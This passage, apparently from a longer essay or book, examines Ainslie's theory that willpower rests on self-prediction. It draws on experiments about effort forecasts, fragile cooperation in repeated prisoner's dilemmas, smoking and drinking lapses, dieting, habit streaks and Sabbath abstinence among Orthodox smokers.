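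Many subjects wanted to work harder than they did. Before the first session, 70 per cent chose to commit themselves to at least 20 screens, but only 54 per cent completed that many. On average they had estimated a 64 per cent chance of doing so, so they partly foresaw the problem. Before the second session, 58 per cent chose high effort, but only 44 per cent followed through.

Of the people who worked hard in the first session, 73 per cent worked hard in the second, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not. The drinker needs a gap of about 40 percentage points between p and q, and this one was 64. But it compares different people, some of whom were more industrious, or minded the task less, and would have worked hard in both sessions anyway. A lazy subject could not assume that forcing himself through 20 screens in the first week would raise his own chance of working hard in the second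 by 64 points.

Before the first session, subjects gave a probability for each combination of high and low effort over the two days. From these answers, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann calculated how much each person expected to revise his forecast for the second session after seeing what he did in the first. The table compares those expected revisions with the actual ones for the 152 people whose answers allowed the calculation.

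| Chance of high effort in the second session | People who made a low effort in the first session | People who made a high effort in the first session |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the first session | 37% | 79% |
| Forecast they expected to make after it | 30% | 81% |
| Forecast they really made after it | 18% | 84% |
| Share who then made a high effort | 7% | 75% |

The people who did little work had expected such a result to lower their forecast by only 8 points, but they lowered it by 20. Their new forecasts were close to what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, would have given from the same optimistic starting view. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann also calculated that the revisions improved people's chances of winning a prize for accurate forecasting by eight times as much as their first answers implied.

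About half of the subjects did a different task in the second session, counting zeros in tables of digits. They learned about as much from the first session as the others did, and their advance estimates of how much they would learn were too low by about the same amount. People can therefore apply the lesson of one lapse to a somewhat different temptation, even if they don't foresee doing so.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann point out that Ainslie's kind of self-control requires people to see their present and later behaviour as connected. Since their subjects hardly saw the connection in advance, they conclude that people will find the method hard to use. They did not test whether a stronger belief in the connection would have made anyone work harder.

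Ainslie's reply that nobody had asked these people to control themselves is somewhat persuasive, and with only one later session at stake they also had little to gain from setting a good example. But many subjects wanted to commit themselves to more work, which shows that they had a problem a resolution might have solved. Ainslie also says elsewhere that a test case doesn't require an explicit rule and may come from a vague awareness that one will probably keep doing what one does this time. The Munich subjects showed little sign of that awareness. If people have it only after making a deliberate resolution, fewer everyday choices depend on precedents than Ainslie supposes.

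The experiment fits better with what Ainslie says about the aftermath of a lapse. People who fell short did lose confidence in their later effort, and they were right to, but they had not foreseen this loss. Foreseeing it might have deterred them. A drinker who lacked the same foresight would give in on the first evening without much fear of the consequences, and would realize only the next day how much less he trusted himself.

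## One false defection: an experiment on how cooperation breaks

The Munich subjects who fell short in their first session trusted themselves less afterwards, but the experiment ended too soon to show how much good behaviour it takes to restore that trust. That question is easier to study between two people, because an experimenter can change one player's expectations by lying about the other's last move.

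### Breaking a stable pattern

In *The fragility of cooperation*, Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues (2002) studied how cooperation breaks in 45 pairs of people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. They related the results to bargaining between a person's successive selves. The games lasted a median of 1,807 trials, and more pairs settled into steady cooperation than steady defection.

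Once a pair's play was stable, the experimenters gave both players false reports of each other's choices. In a cooperating pair, each player was told that the other had defected. In a defecting pair, each was told that the other had started to cooperate. Then the reports changed back, so each player's partner seemed to return to his old choice.

Cooperation was more common than defection but also more fragile. Cooperating players changed their choices more in response to the false reports than defecting players did (p = 0.006), and the disruption lasted longer (p < 0.001). Differences this large would be unlikely if the two groups really responded alike. Among defecting pairs, one apparent return to defection undid the effect of four false cooperations, whereas among cooperating pairs, a single false defection still affected play after the partner had apparently cooperated seven times.

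Players using tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move, would have recovered after one friendly report. Real mutual retaliation can't explain the delay either, because the experimenters were still making up the reports during the recovery trials. A player who retaliated still saw his partner cooperating steadily, yet his play remained disturbed.

Ainslie and Monterosso hold that a rule becomes harder to keep each time a person breaks it and easier to keep each time they follow it. If people treat their own record as these players treated their partners' records, one lapse weakens a rule much more than following it once strengthens it.

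This could apply to the evening drinker too. After the wedding, his chance of abstaining on later nights if he abstained tonight fell from 0.9 to 0.5, and his chance if he drank fell to 0.2. If each sober evening restores the first chance by the same amount, and seven are not enough to restore it fully, then each restores less than 0.06. The gap between the two chances is now 0.3, and his rule needs a gap of about 0.40 to hold, so he first has to stay sober for at least two evenings on which he prefers to drink. The experiment gave its players their recovery trials, but the drinker has to produce his own when his confidence is lowest.

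This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many trials of a game correspond to one evening. Seven trials are also few compared with 1,807, and the damage may have faded later. William & Mary's *New study shows how — and why — cooperation declines over time*, a news release about research published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that cooperation in groups fell and rebounded over many cycles rather than only declining.

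### Two players and one drinker

The asymmetry may come partly from the structure of the game. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs differ from the experiment's, a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 points instead of 3, and he can protect himself by defecting too. A defector whose partner starts to cooperate gets 5 instead of 1, which gives him an immediate reason to keep defecting. Even if both players drew equally strong conclusions from what they saw, only the cooperator would have a pressing reason to change.

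The drinker does not need this kind of protection. If he drank last night, abstaining tonight still means giving up a drink worth 5 for a clear day that he values at 4. Only his expectations about later nights have changed. Part of the cooperators' reaction may therefore not apply to him.

The players also had separate winnings and could blame each other. A player who believed his partner had betrayed him after a long run of cooperation may have been angry or wanted to teach the partner a lesson. As Bratman objects, a drinker on Tuesday can't retaliate against his Monday self. The pairs had also sorted themselves into cooperators and defectors, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of people. Those who settled into defection may have been less responsive to their partners from the start.

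The invented defection partly supports the analogy. Nobody had really defected, so a mistaken belief about the partner was enough to disrupt cooperation, which fits Ainslie's view that a lapse does its damage by changing expectations. But an experimenter could hardly invent a lapse for the drinker. If he chose to drink, the lapse is real and he knows something about why it happened, whereas the players were told only that their partner had switched.

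### A partner that never forgives

Duffy and colleagues removed anger and blame by replacing the partner with a computer program, their grim-trigger robot. In the January 2026 version of the study, mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points a round and mutual defection earned each 30. A player who defected alone got 120, and the other got 15. As in the earlier example, always cooperating earns more on average than always defecting if the chance of another round is above one half, and less if it is below.

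Duffy and colleagues tested 100 students and 149 online workers, then another 101 students who played mostly longer games. Each person played 24 games and knew in advance the chance of another round. They had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing, and during the games the screen showed them what the program would do next. Even so, only 2 per cent of the first group of students, 1 per cent of the online workers and 3 per cent of the later group of students made every choice as the theory prescribes.

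The subjects cooperated more when another round was more likely. When the chance of another round was 10 per cent, about 10 per cent of the first students cooperated in the opening round, and when it was 70 per cent, 76 per cent did. But many who began by cooperating defected later in the same game, apparently hoping to do so in the last round. In one game with an 85 per cent chance of another round each time, a student cooperated five times and defected in the sixth round, which turned out to be the last. This earned 45 points more than steady cooperation would have. Two games later, at the same odds, the student did the same, but the game ran for 15 rounds. The student got 765 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 1,125.

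The chance of another round stayed the same no matter how long a game had lasted. A player who defects because he thinks the game is nearly over is making a bet similar to that of a drinker who allows himself one last drink because he thinks the temptations are nearly over. In the first two groups, attempts to defect just before the end became more common with practice.

Just over half of the people in the first two groups, and about 60 per cent of the later students, also tried at least once to restart cooperation after ending it themselves. Trying was always a mistake against this program, because it earned 15 points instead of 30 and could not bring cooperation back. Some may have pressed the wrong button or wanted to check that the program behaved as described, but between a quarter and a third of each group tried in at least three games.

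These results pose a problem for any theory in which people keep a rule because they expect one lapse to end it for good. Many subjects handled that threat badly even when it was certain and displayed in front of them, whereas the drinker has only a vague expectation about himself. The points became money only after the session, so nobody had to resist a craving, which makes the experiment a better test of reasoning. But for the same reason, it provides little evidence of how strongly the fear of a lasting loss can restrain someone whose drink is within reach.

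The subjects' attempts to restart cooperation also contrast with the slow recovery that Monterosso and colleagues observed. These subjects had defected themselves, whereas the players in Monterosso's experiment thought their partners had defected. People may be more willing to resume cooperation after defecting themselves than after someone else defects. The drinker is in both positions, since he committed the lapse and will bear its consequences.

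### When a defection may be an accident

A partner who defects may have meant to cooperate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, built such accidents into a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 384 subjects at Harvard. After each round there was a seven in eight chance of another. In most sessions the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. It told that player about the reversal, but the partner saw only the resulting move and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

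The table shows the results for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, where a player could give up 2 points so that the partner got 8. It covers the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience.

| Chance that the computer reversed a choice | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after having stopped | Cooperation in all rounds |
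|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the behaviour in the second column "leniency" and in the third "forgiveness". Both were more common when accidents were possible. Many players said they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection and stopped cooperating only after two or three. Where the payoffs allowed cooperation to sustain itself, the successful strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving.

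Even though players were lenient, overall cooperation was well below its error-free level when one choice in eight went wrong. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that noise in the payoffs, which made it harder for players to infer what their partners had done, inhibited cooperation. It is not settled exactly which strategies people used. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the Harvard data and found that a strategy they call Payback accounts for most of the evidence that had seemed to favour tit-for-tat.

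Lenient players can also be exploited. One common strategy, tit-for-two-tats, stops cooperating only after two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating with a partner who defects every other round. If no accidents occur, that partner alternates between 8 and 6 points, an average of 7 per round, while the lenient player averages 2. Two steady cooperators would each get 6 per round.

A drinker who forgives himself any single drink can exploit his own rule in the same way. He could drink every second night, starting tonight, and never break a rule against drinking two nights running. Yet even with the bottle in front of him, he would rather stay sober for ten nights, which he values at 16.16, compared with 15.96 for drinking every second night and 14.64 for drinking every night.

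### How to answer one's own lapse

Players in the Harvard experiment had good reason to be lenient because they couldn't see what their partners had intended. Rand and Fudenberg ran a version in which the computer still reversed some choices, but players could see the intended ones. Players then cooperated about as much as in games without errors, and most responded only to what their partner had meant to do. When cooperation was especially rewarding, some also overlooked an attempted defection if the computer had changed it to cooperation.

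A person usually knows more about his own intentions than about anyone else's. If the drinker took a glass of punch without knowing it contained rum, he has learned almost nothing about his will and has no reason to trust it less. If he knew, the case for leniency towards accidents doesn't apply. His drink at the wedding is harder to classify, because he meant to drink but the temptation was unusually strong. It should lower his confidence in himself at other weddings more than on quiet evenings at home.

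He can still forgive the lapse by accepting that he broke the rule and keeping it the next evening. This differs from leniency, which would mean deciding that the drink didn't count. Resuming cooperation was futile against Duffy and colleagues' program, but no program forces the drinker's later selves to go on drinking. Copying the players who punished a defection before forgiving it would be a mistake, because they punished by defecting, which for him would mean another drink.

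But, as in the economists' models, he has less reason to refuse the drink if he expects to forgive himself. The experiments with accidents don't remove this problem, but they suggest that his response should depend on what the lapse reveals. He might resume the rule after any lapse, but treat a deliberate drink on an ordinary evening as a reason to trust himself less and to keep alcohol out of the house for a while.

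Ainslie and Monterosso describe two less honest ways of protecting a rule. One is to avoid noticing the lapse, which is how money can disappear despite a strict budget. They compare this to a country that has threatened war over a certain event and, when it happens, would rather appear not to have seen it. The other is to treat the situation where the will failed as a special case. The drinker may decide that he can't resist alcohol at weddings, which protects his confidence on other evenings. But at the next wedding he will have only his earlier failure to judge by, and he may not even try to refuse. Ainslie and Monterosso think people give up control over particular fears and appetites this way, until the urge seems to leave them no choice.

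## The first cigarette after quitting, and other first lapses

Ainslie thinks that relapse into addiction shows most clearly how much willpower depends on what people expect themselves to do. On his theory, a smoker who has one cigarette after quitting may keep smoking because she no longer trusts herself to stop.

But she might relapse for other reasons. The nicotine in the first cigarette could revive her craving, whatever she concluded about herself. Or she might have been more dependent, more stressed or weaker-willed than other quitters all along, and this could have caused both the first cigarette and the later ones. In that case the first cigarette would be an early sign of the relapse but would not help cause it.

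### How often a lapse becomes a relapse

*Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation* (Kirchner, 2008) reports that about 85 to 95 per cent of smokers who lapse after quitting eventually relapse. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* puts the risk after a single cigarette at 95 per cent. These figures don't show that the first cigarette makes relapse more likely. *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse* (2025) gives the same figure, 95 per cent, for all unassisted attempts to quit, and because every relapse starts with a first cigarette, people who have lapsed must relapse at least as often as quitters in general. Suppose 100 people try to quit, 97 of them lapse and 95 relapse. Then about 98 per cent of those who lapse also relapse, and this could happen even if the first cigarette had no effect.

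People who get help, or who get through the first weeks, do somewhat better. *Reasons for smoking relapse according to time since quit attempt* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of smokers who have both counselling and medication are abstinent after a year. *Rationalizations and identity conflict following smoking relapse* reports that 75 per cent of smokers who manage four weeks without smoking relapse within the first year.

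The rate also depends on what counts as a relapse. Kirchner followed 305 smokers for the first seven weeks of an attempt to quit, and defined relapse as smoking at least five cigarettes a day for three days running. Two thirds of the smokers (203) lapsed, but only 28 of these, or 14 per cent, relapsed within the seven weeks. The other 175 lapsed about eight times each on average, and 58 of them smoked on at least ten occasions. Many of the 175 might have counted as relapsed over a longer period or by a looser definition.

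Drinkers' lapses vary as much as smokers' do. The psychologist William Miller writes in *Featured Research* that abstainers quite often have a drink or two and then decide to stop again. He objects to the word "relapse" because it suggests that any drink means a loss of control. Someone who has learned to expect that loss of control may stop trying to resist after the first glass, and so bring it about.

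### The abstinence violation effect

The psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon proposed in the 1980s that the reaction to a lapse largely determines what happens next. In the harmful reaction, which they called the abstinence violation effect, a smoker blames her lapse on a lasting trait that affects every situation, such as a lack of willpower. She feels guilty and loses confidence that she can abstain. She is then more likely to smoke again, which seems to confirm her explanation. If she blames an unusually stressful day instead, the lapse should do little damage.

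This theory gives one reason the evening drinker's confidence might fall so far after the wedding. It differs slightly from Ainslie's on guilt. Marlatt and Gordon count guilt among the painful feelings that drive further smoking, while Ainslie writes that a serious lapse is threatening because the person can realistically expect less self-control in future, not because she decides to punish herself.

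Susan Curry, Marlatt and Gordon tested the theory in 1987 by asking people who had tried to quit smoking about their lapses. Those who had relapsed tended to blame lasting, general faults in themselves, and smokers who did this also had less confidence. In 1981 Mark Condiotte and Edward Lichtenstein had likewise found that relapsed smokers often blamed themselves for the first lapse and remembered feeling guilty.

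But these smokers already knew how their attempt had ended. As Kirchner points out, someone who has relapsed may reason backwards that she must have been weak and felt guilty. Her answers would look the same whether lost confidence caused the relapse, nicotine caused it, or she made up the explanation afterwards. John Baer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by interviewing smokers one, two and three months after treatment. Guilt after a lapse was associated with later relapse, but the smokers' explanations and confidence were not.

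### Lapses recorded as they happened

The psychologist Saul Shiffman and his colleagues gave smokers palmtop computers to record each lapse and how they felt about it within minutes. *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations* (Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues, 1997) includes records from 105 people who logged a first lapse this way. After smoking, they felt guilty and discouraged, and they were less confident that they could abstain.

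The reaction is real, but it did not depend on the factors the theory predicts. Smokers who blamed the lapse on something they could have controlled felt worse and guiltier, but how they explained it did not affect how much confidence they lost. The reaction was also no stronger in people who had smoked more or abstained longer. Resisting a temptation did not raise confidence either, which does not fit well with the idea that each success strengthens a rule. Some other studies found that resisting raised confidence, and at least one found that it lowered it.

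Shiffman and colleagues (1996), in *Progression from a Smoking Lapse to Relapse*, followed 133 people for three months to see whether their reactions to a first lapse predicted what they did next. Blame, mood and confidence generally did not predict relapse, but people who felt like giving up on quitting after the first lapse had a second one sooner. More dependent smokers also relapsed faster, which fits the idea that the same underlying problem causes both lapse and relapse. The amount smoked in the first lapse made no difference, although one might expect more nicotine to revive more craving.

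One reaction may not tell us enough when people lapse many times, so Kirchner also studied reactions to later lapses. His smokers were in a trial of nicotine patches between 1997 and 2000, and had smoked about 25 cigarettes a day before quitting. After a lapse, they used a computer to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident, encouraged and guilty they felt, how much the slip was their fault, how good or bad they felt overall, and how much they wanted to give up. Kirchner, Shiffman and Paul Wileyto published the research in *Relapse dynamics during smoking cessation* (2011).

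The table shows how a difference of one point on these scales changed the rate at which people went on to another lapse.

| Rating | One point higher after the first lapse | One point higher after the latest lapse | One point up from the lapse before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in abstaining | 7% slower | 5% slower | 5% slower |
| Wish to give up | 6% faster | 4% faster | No clear effect |
| Guilt | No clear effect | No clear effect | 4% slower |
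| Self-blame | No clear effect | Slower as lapses mounted up | No clear effect |
| Bad feeling overall | No clear effect | No clear effect | 5% faster |

None of the reactions to the first lapse predicted who would relapse, but with only 28 relapses, Kirchner could easily have missed a modest effect. Confidence predicted how soon the next lapse came, both after the first lapse and after later ones. Confidence is the part of the abstinence violation effect that matters most to Ainslie, and it also has the best support. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, a 2011 review, describes related diary studies in which lower confidence in the days after a lapse predicted relapse itself.

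The effect is small compared with the collapse in the drinker's example. His confidence fell by 0.4, which would be four points on Kirchner's scale if we could treat the ratings as probabilities. At 5 per cent a point, the next lapse would come about 23 per cent faster. Wearing an active nicotine patch instead of a dummy one made much more difference than a few points of confidence, roughly halving the rate of further lapses.

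Confidence also fell by an average of about 0.1 points with each lapse, and stopped falling after about the tenth lapse. Some people grew more confident as they went on. Kirchner concludes that people gradually lose faith in their ability to quit, rather than losing it all at once. His figures start with the rating after the first lapse, so they leave out any drop that the first cigarette caused. Still, they don't show the runaway loss of confidence that the drinker suffered in the days after the wedding. The lapses did speed up at first, with each of the first five coming about 23 per cent faster than the one before, but after the tenth they levelled out at about one a day.

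The results for guilt and self-blame went against Marlatt and Gordon's theory. A rise in guilt was associated with a slower return to smoking, and so was self-blame once people had lapsed several times. Kirchner suggests that these feelings acted as a wake-up call. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse makes people think less of their own will, but a smoker who blames herself may instead conclude that she didn't try hard enough and can try harder. The computer's question was only whether the slip was her fault, and she could answer yes whether she believed she had a lasting weakness or just hadn't tried hard enough.

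Shame may do more harm than guilt. *Examining Links Between Distinct Affective States and Tobacco Lapse* (2024) describes a diary study of 220 African American adults trying to give up tobacco. They were more likely to lapse when they felt more ashamed than usual, but people who generally felt guiltier than others were also more likely to lapse. One possible reading is that guilt about a particular cigarette prompts people to make up for it, while shame about the kind of person they are does not, though the study did not test this.

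Diaries record a smoker's reaction to one lapse before the next happens, which interviews after the event could not do. But they can't rule out that something else causes both the reaction and the next lapse. According to *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, smokers' confidence was already lower on the day before a lapse, and in one study it dropped abruptly when their urges peaked. A smoker who is losing the struggle to quit may know it, and her low confidence after a lapse may accurately predict the next one without causing it. Kirchner's adjustment for each person's reaction to the first lapse accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for temporary changes such as a bad week.

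*Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* (Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 61 studies that followed smokers in this way. Lapses were strongly associated with relapse, and people tended to lapse when they had cravings or were near reminders of smoking. Those conditions can easily persist after the first cigarette and help cause the second one too.

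### Lapses that an experimenter arranges

An experimenter can rule out a common cause of lapse and relapse by randomly assigning who lapses. Shadel, Martino and colleagues (2011), in *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers*, did this with 63 people who had gone 48 hours without smoking. They assigned some at random to smoke two cigarettes of their favourite brand within half an hour and the rest to wait that long without smoking. They then followed everyone daily for two weeks, counting seven straight days of smoking as a relapse.

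The people who had smoked relapsed at about twice the rate of the others. Because they were chosen at random, weaker willpower can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that a first lapse itself makes relapse more likely. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from barely above the other group's rate to more than four times that rate.

Surges in craving accounted for part of the difference, which fits a drug-based explanation. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* proposes that a smoker's brain gradually adapts during abstinence in a way that holds craving down. In this account, a cigarette suppresses craving at once, but the brain then undoes the adaptation to restore its balance, and craving returns almost as strongly as when she first quit.

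Lost self-trust is a less natural explanation for these relapses, because the smokers were following a researcher's instructions, not giving in to temptation, and so had little reason to doubt their willpower. But they knew they had smoked, and may have felt that they had spoiled their attempt and would have to start again. The taste and smell could also have revived the craving without nicotine. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to vary nicotine and people's beliefs about it independently.

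In 1977, Stephen Maisto, Robert Lauerman and Vincent Adesso discussed experiments in which alcoholic volunteers drank either punch containing alcohol or a placebo that tasted the same. The volunteers' craving depended on whether they believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. Ainslie cites this result as evidence against a purely physical explanation of relapse.

This result counts against the idea that one drink chemically triggers an irresistible craving, at least at the dose the volunteers drank. It doesn't show that they had lost faith in their willpower, since they too drank because an experimenter had handed them the glass. They may have craved more because they believed, as many recovering alcoholics do, that one drink always leads to more, or because they associated the thought of alcohol with its effects. Craving is also different from drinking, and a result about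 alcohol may not hold for nicotine.

Ex-smokers often hold a similar belief, that one cigarette would lead them back to regular smoking, and it can help them. In *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse*, a 26-year-old woman says that if she smoked again she would be "straight back into it". A 36-year-old man recalls that in earlier attempts to quit, an occasional cigarette became a couple more and then ten a day. Such memories helped some of these people stay off cigarettes. Miller worries about the belief's effect after someone has smoked. Ainslie's theory would predict both effects, since a person who thinks that one cigarette will ruin everything has a strong reason to refuse it but little reason to refuse the next.

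### Dieters and milkshakes

Dieters also lapse, though no drug is involved. In 1975 the psychologists Peter Herman and Deborah Mack invited female students to what they described as a taste test. Some had to drink one or two milkshakes first, and then all of them could eat as much ice cream as they liked while they rated it. After a milkshake, students who usually restricted their eating ate more ice cream, while the others ate less. Janet Polivy, Herman's longtime collaborator, found that a similar effect depended on whether people believed the first food was fattening. Herman and Polivy called dieters' overeating after a lapse the "what-the-hell effect".

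Ainslie counts this as the dieter's version of the abstinence violation effect. But the students had to drink the milkshake, so, like the cigarettes in Shadel's experiment, it wasn't a sign of weak will. A simpler explanation is that a student allows herself a certain number of calories a day and the milkshake has already used them up. She has then broken today's limit whether or not she eats the ice cream. She is in the same position as the smoker whose future the angel foretold, but only until midnight. If this is right, she would return to her diet the next morning, whereas a loss of trust in herself should disrupt it for longer.

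Later research has not always reproduced the effect. In 1991 Michael Lowe and colleagues found that people who were currently dieting ate less after a milkshake than without one. People who scored as restrained eaters but were not dieting at the time ate more. In 2009 Janet Tomiyama and colleagues had restrained eaters record what they ate in daily life. The participants did not overeat after breaking their diets, even when they broke them with a milkshake the researchers had given them. The original overeating may therefore have had more to do with a free supply of ice cream in a laboratory than with how diets fail at home.

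### Missed days and broken streaks

People who are forming a new habit seem to recover easily from a missed day. In a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, 96 volunteers each chose something to do every day in the same setting for 12 weeks, such as eating a piece of fruit or drinking a bottle of water with lunch. They regularly rated how automatic the behavior had become. Missing a single day made almost no difference to how the habit developed.

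Ainslie replies that such habits face hardly any temptation. Someone who forgets her water at lunch has not given in to anything, so she has no reason to doubt that she will drink it tomorrow. He thinks that even when a habit does depend on a rule, missing a day does little harm if there is a good excuse, such as a storm that keeps a runner indoors.

The reply is reasonable, and it narrows the theory to rules that people are tempted to break. It could be tested by having people take up habits that range from pleasant to very unpleasant and choosing at random who misses a day without an excuse. If the reply is right, a missed day should do more damage when the temptation to skip is stronger. Lally's study could not show this, because the volunteers chose easy habits and missed days for reasons of their own. They also rated how automatic the behaviour was, not how much they trusted themselves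 to continue.

Breaking a visible run of successes can discourage people even when little else is at stake. In seven studies published in 2023, the consumer researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch varied how a log, like those in fitness and language apps, displayed people's past behaviour. People were more likely to carry on when the log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, although they had done the same things. A break discouraged them more if they blamed themselves for it, and less if they could repair the streak.

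The effect of self-blame resembles what Marlatt and Gordon's theory describes, but Silverman and Barasch think that people had come to value the streak for its own sake, which is closer to Rachlin's view that a pattern has a value that one lapse can spoil. The two groups' real behaviour was the same, so they had the same evidence about their willpower, and the display must have influenced them in some other way. A smoker who counts her days without a cigarette and then lapses may lose both a number she was proud of and some of her confidence that she can quit. An app could restore the number, but it would have no such direct way to restore her confidence.

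## Smokers who do not smoke on the Sabbath: bright lines, exceptions and rigid rules

Orthodox Jews who smoke go without cigarettes for about 25 hours every week, because their religion forbids smoking from sundown on Friday until Saturday night. In 2005 the Israeli psychologist Reuven Dar and his colleagues asked 20 Orthodox heavy smokers to recall how strongly they had craved a cigarette at several points during each of three days: a Sabbath, a workday on which they smoked as usual, and a workday on which the researchers had asked them not to smoke. Their craving was weaker on the Sabbath than on either workday, and they were somewhat less irritable.

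The smokers went without cigarettes on both the Sabbath and the second workday, so a lack of nicotine can't explain why the Sabbath was easier. HospiMedica's *Cigarette Cravings May Result from Habit, Not Addiction* reports that craving was very low on Sabbath morning, when the smokers knew they could not smoke for at least ten hours, and then gradually increased. *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data* (Frenk and Dar, 2011) contrasts the absence of craving that morning with high craving on an ordinary workday. Comparing whole days is safer, since this contrast exaggerates the effect because on all three days craving was lower in the morning than on the evening before.

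In 2010 Dar's group reported a similar study of flight attendants who smoked. The attendants rated their craving on flights of about 10 to 13 hours and on return trips with two flights of three to five hours each. According to Frenk and Dar, their craving depended more on how soon the plane would land than on how long they had gone without a cigarette.

Ainslie (2020), in *Willpower with and without effort*, takes both studies as evidence that a rule needs little effort when a person is sure of keeping it. He overstates the results in writing that neither group had an urge to smoke during the forbidden hours, since the attendants' craving grew as landing approached. But that growth fits both his view that craving depends on the chance of satisfying it and the steep rise of the hyperbolic curve just before a reward is due.

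But this explanation works whatever keeps the smoker from smoking. An attendant who lit a cigarette in the cabin would probably lose her job, so we learn little about personal rules from her calm. The Orthodox smoker is a better case, because he could smoke behind a locked door. But his family might smell it, and he believes that God would know. Ainslie replies that religious people choose and maintain these incentives themselves. That reply is fair for someone who could leave the religion without losing much, but less so for someone who would lose his friends and perhaps his marriage.

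The Sabbath also removes many things that prompt people to smoke, such as coffee breaks with colleagues. The flight study avoids this problem because the third hour of a short flight is much like the third hour of a long one, but smoking on a flight carries a stronger outside sanction than smoking on the Sabbath. Neither study isolates a rule that only the smoker enforces.

*Nicotine Addiction and Withdrawal among Orthodox Jews* (2017) found that Orthodox and non-Orthodox male smokers were both strongly dependent on nicotine and had similar craving after a weekday night without cigarettes. Yet the Orthodox men had little craving and few withdrawal symptoms on the Sabbath, when they abstained for much longer. The pattern may not be limited to nicotine. In *Electronic Media Abstinence in Sabbath Observant Jews* (2020), a very small study of ten people, participants felt less discomfort without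 their electronic devices on the Sabbath than on a weekday.

Smoking on the other six days doesn't seem to make it hard for these smokers to abstain on the Sabbath. This is a puzzle for a simple version of the precedent theory, in which every cigarette is a precedent for the next choice. But a smoker who lights up on Friday afternoon learns nothing from it about what he will do on Saturday, because sundown divides the two days so clearly that he doesn't regard them as cases of the same kind.

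### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

Sundown on Friday is a bright line, a boundary that stands out from all the alternatives. Ainslie borrows the term from lawyers and explains its value with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person could expect the other to think of these choices, though many others would have worked as well. Economists call such an option a focal point, or a Schelling point.

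Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies who cannot negotiate may still both refrain from using poison gas, because neither has to guess what "no gas" means. They would find it much harder to settle on using a little, because each would have to guess how much the other would accept, where, and against whom. Schelling made the same point about cigarettes in his later writing on self-command, where he thought a limit of zero was easier to enforce than a flexible ration.

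The evening drinker's successive selves are in a similar position, since Monday's self cannot negotiate with Tuesday's. If he allows himself two drinks a day, Tuesday's self can easily decide that a limit of three would have been just as reasonable. He may even be right, but Wednesday's self can then make the same argument for four.

The earlier arithmetic shows how this weakens the rule. Suppose a third drink tempts him as much as a first drink tempts an abstainer, so he too needs a gap of about 0.40 between p and q to refuse it. He thinks having it would lower his chance of drinking moderately on later nights only from 0.9 to 0.7, because he could always keep to a limit of three instead. That gap of 0.2 is too small, so he has the drink. An abstainer who expects one drink to lower his chance of later sobriety from 0.9 to 0.3 has a gap of 0.6 and refuses. These numbers are invented, but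 there is good reason to expect a larger gap for the abstainer, because he can't see an obvious place to stop after the first drink.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a more everyday example in his 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. He is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, he values ten more minutes of play more than ten minutes of sleep, and he can make the same comparison every ten minutes until dawn. If he set midnight as his limit early in the evening, he can instead see the choice as stopping now or probably playing all night. Ten past twelve would not work as well, because nothing distinguishes it from twenty past. Alexander calls a limit like midnight a Schelling fence. It works only if he believes that, once past it, he would not stop at the next convenient moment, such as the end of a turn. A player who has often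 stopped at such moments has less reason to fear playing past midnight.

A bright line also spares people from arguing with themselves. Ainslie thinks that a person tempted by a half-permissible exception has to make a legalistic case for it, which takes attention, and risks finding out later that he has fooled himself. Someone whose rule leaves no room for such arguments avoids both problems. People who rate their own self-control highly do report fewer troublesome desires and less deliberate effort to restrain themselves, as we would expect from Ainslie's account. But their desires may have been weaker to begin with.

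Some of the advantage of "no alcohol" over a two-drink limit doesn't come from its being a focal point. A man deciding whether to have a third drink has already had two, which may have impaired his judgement and made him want another. He can also drink more without breaking the two-drink rule by pouring larger glasses.

Total abstinence isn't always possible. A dieter can't give up food, so she has to ban only some kinds of eating, perhaps desserts or snacks between meals, and then decide whether a sweet yoghurt is a dessert. This may help answer Ainslie's question of why the same person can have a strong will against cigarettes and a weak one against food.

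Former smokers usually draw their line around cigarettes rather than nicotine. Frenk and Dar describe a trial of nicotine patches for a bowel disease, in which former smokers received about 35 per cent of a heavy smoker's nicotine for 12 weeks. None reported craving cigarettes afterwards or smoked in the next 12 weeks. On Ainslie's theory this is unsurprising, because they had taken nicotine without breaking a rule. Frenk and Dar conclude that nicotine matters less to smoking than most researchers believe, which would also explain the result. (Both have received consulting fees from Imperial Tobacco, though they state that only academic funds supported their research.) A patch also delivers nicotine slowly and without smoke, so we can't infer from the trial how the same people would have reacted to a cigarette.

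### Exceptions that leave the rule standing

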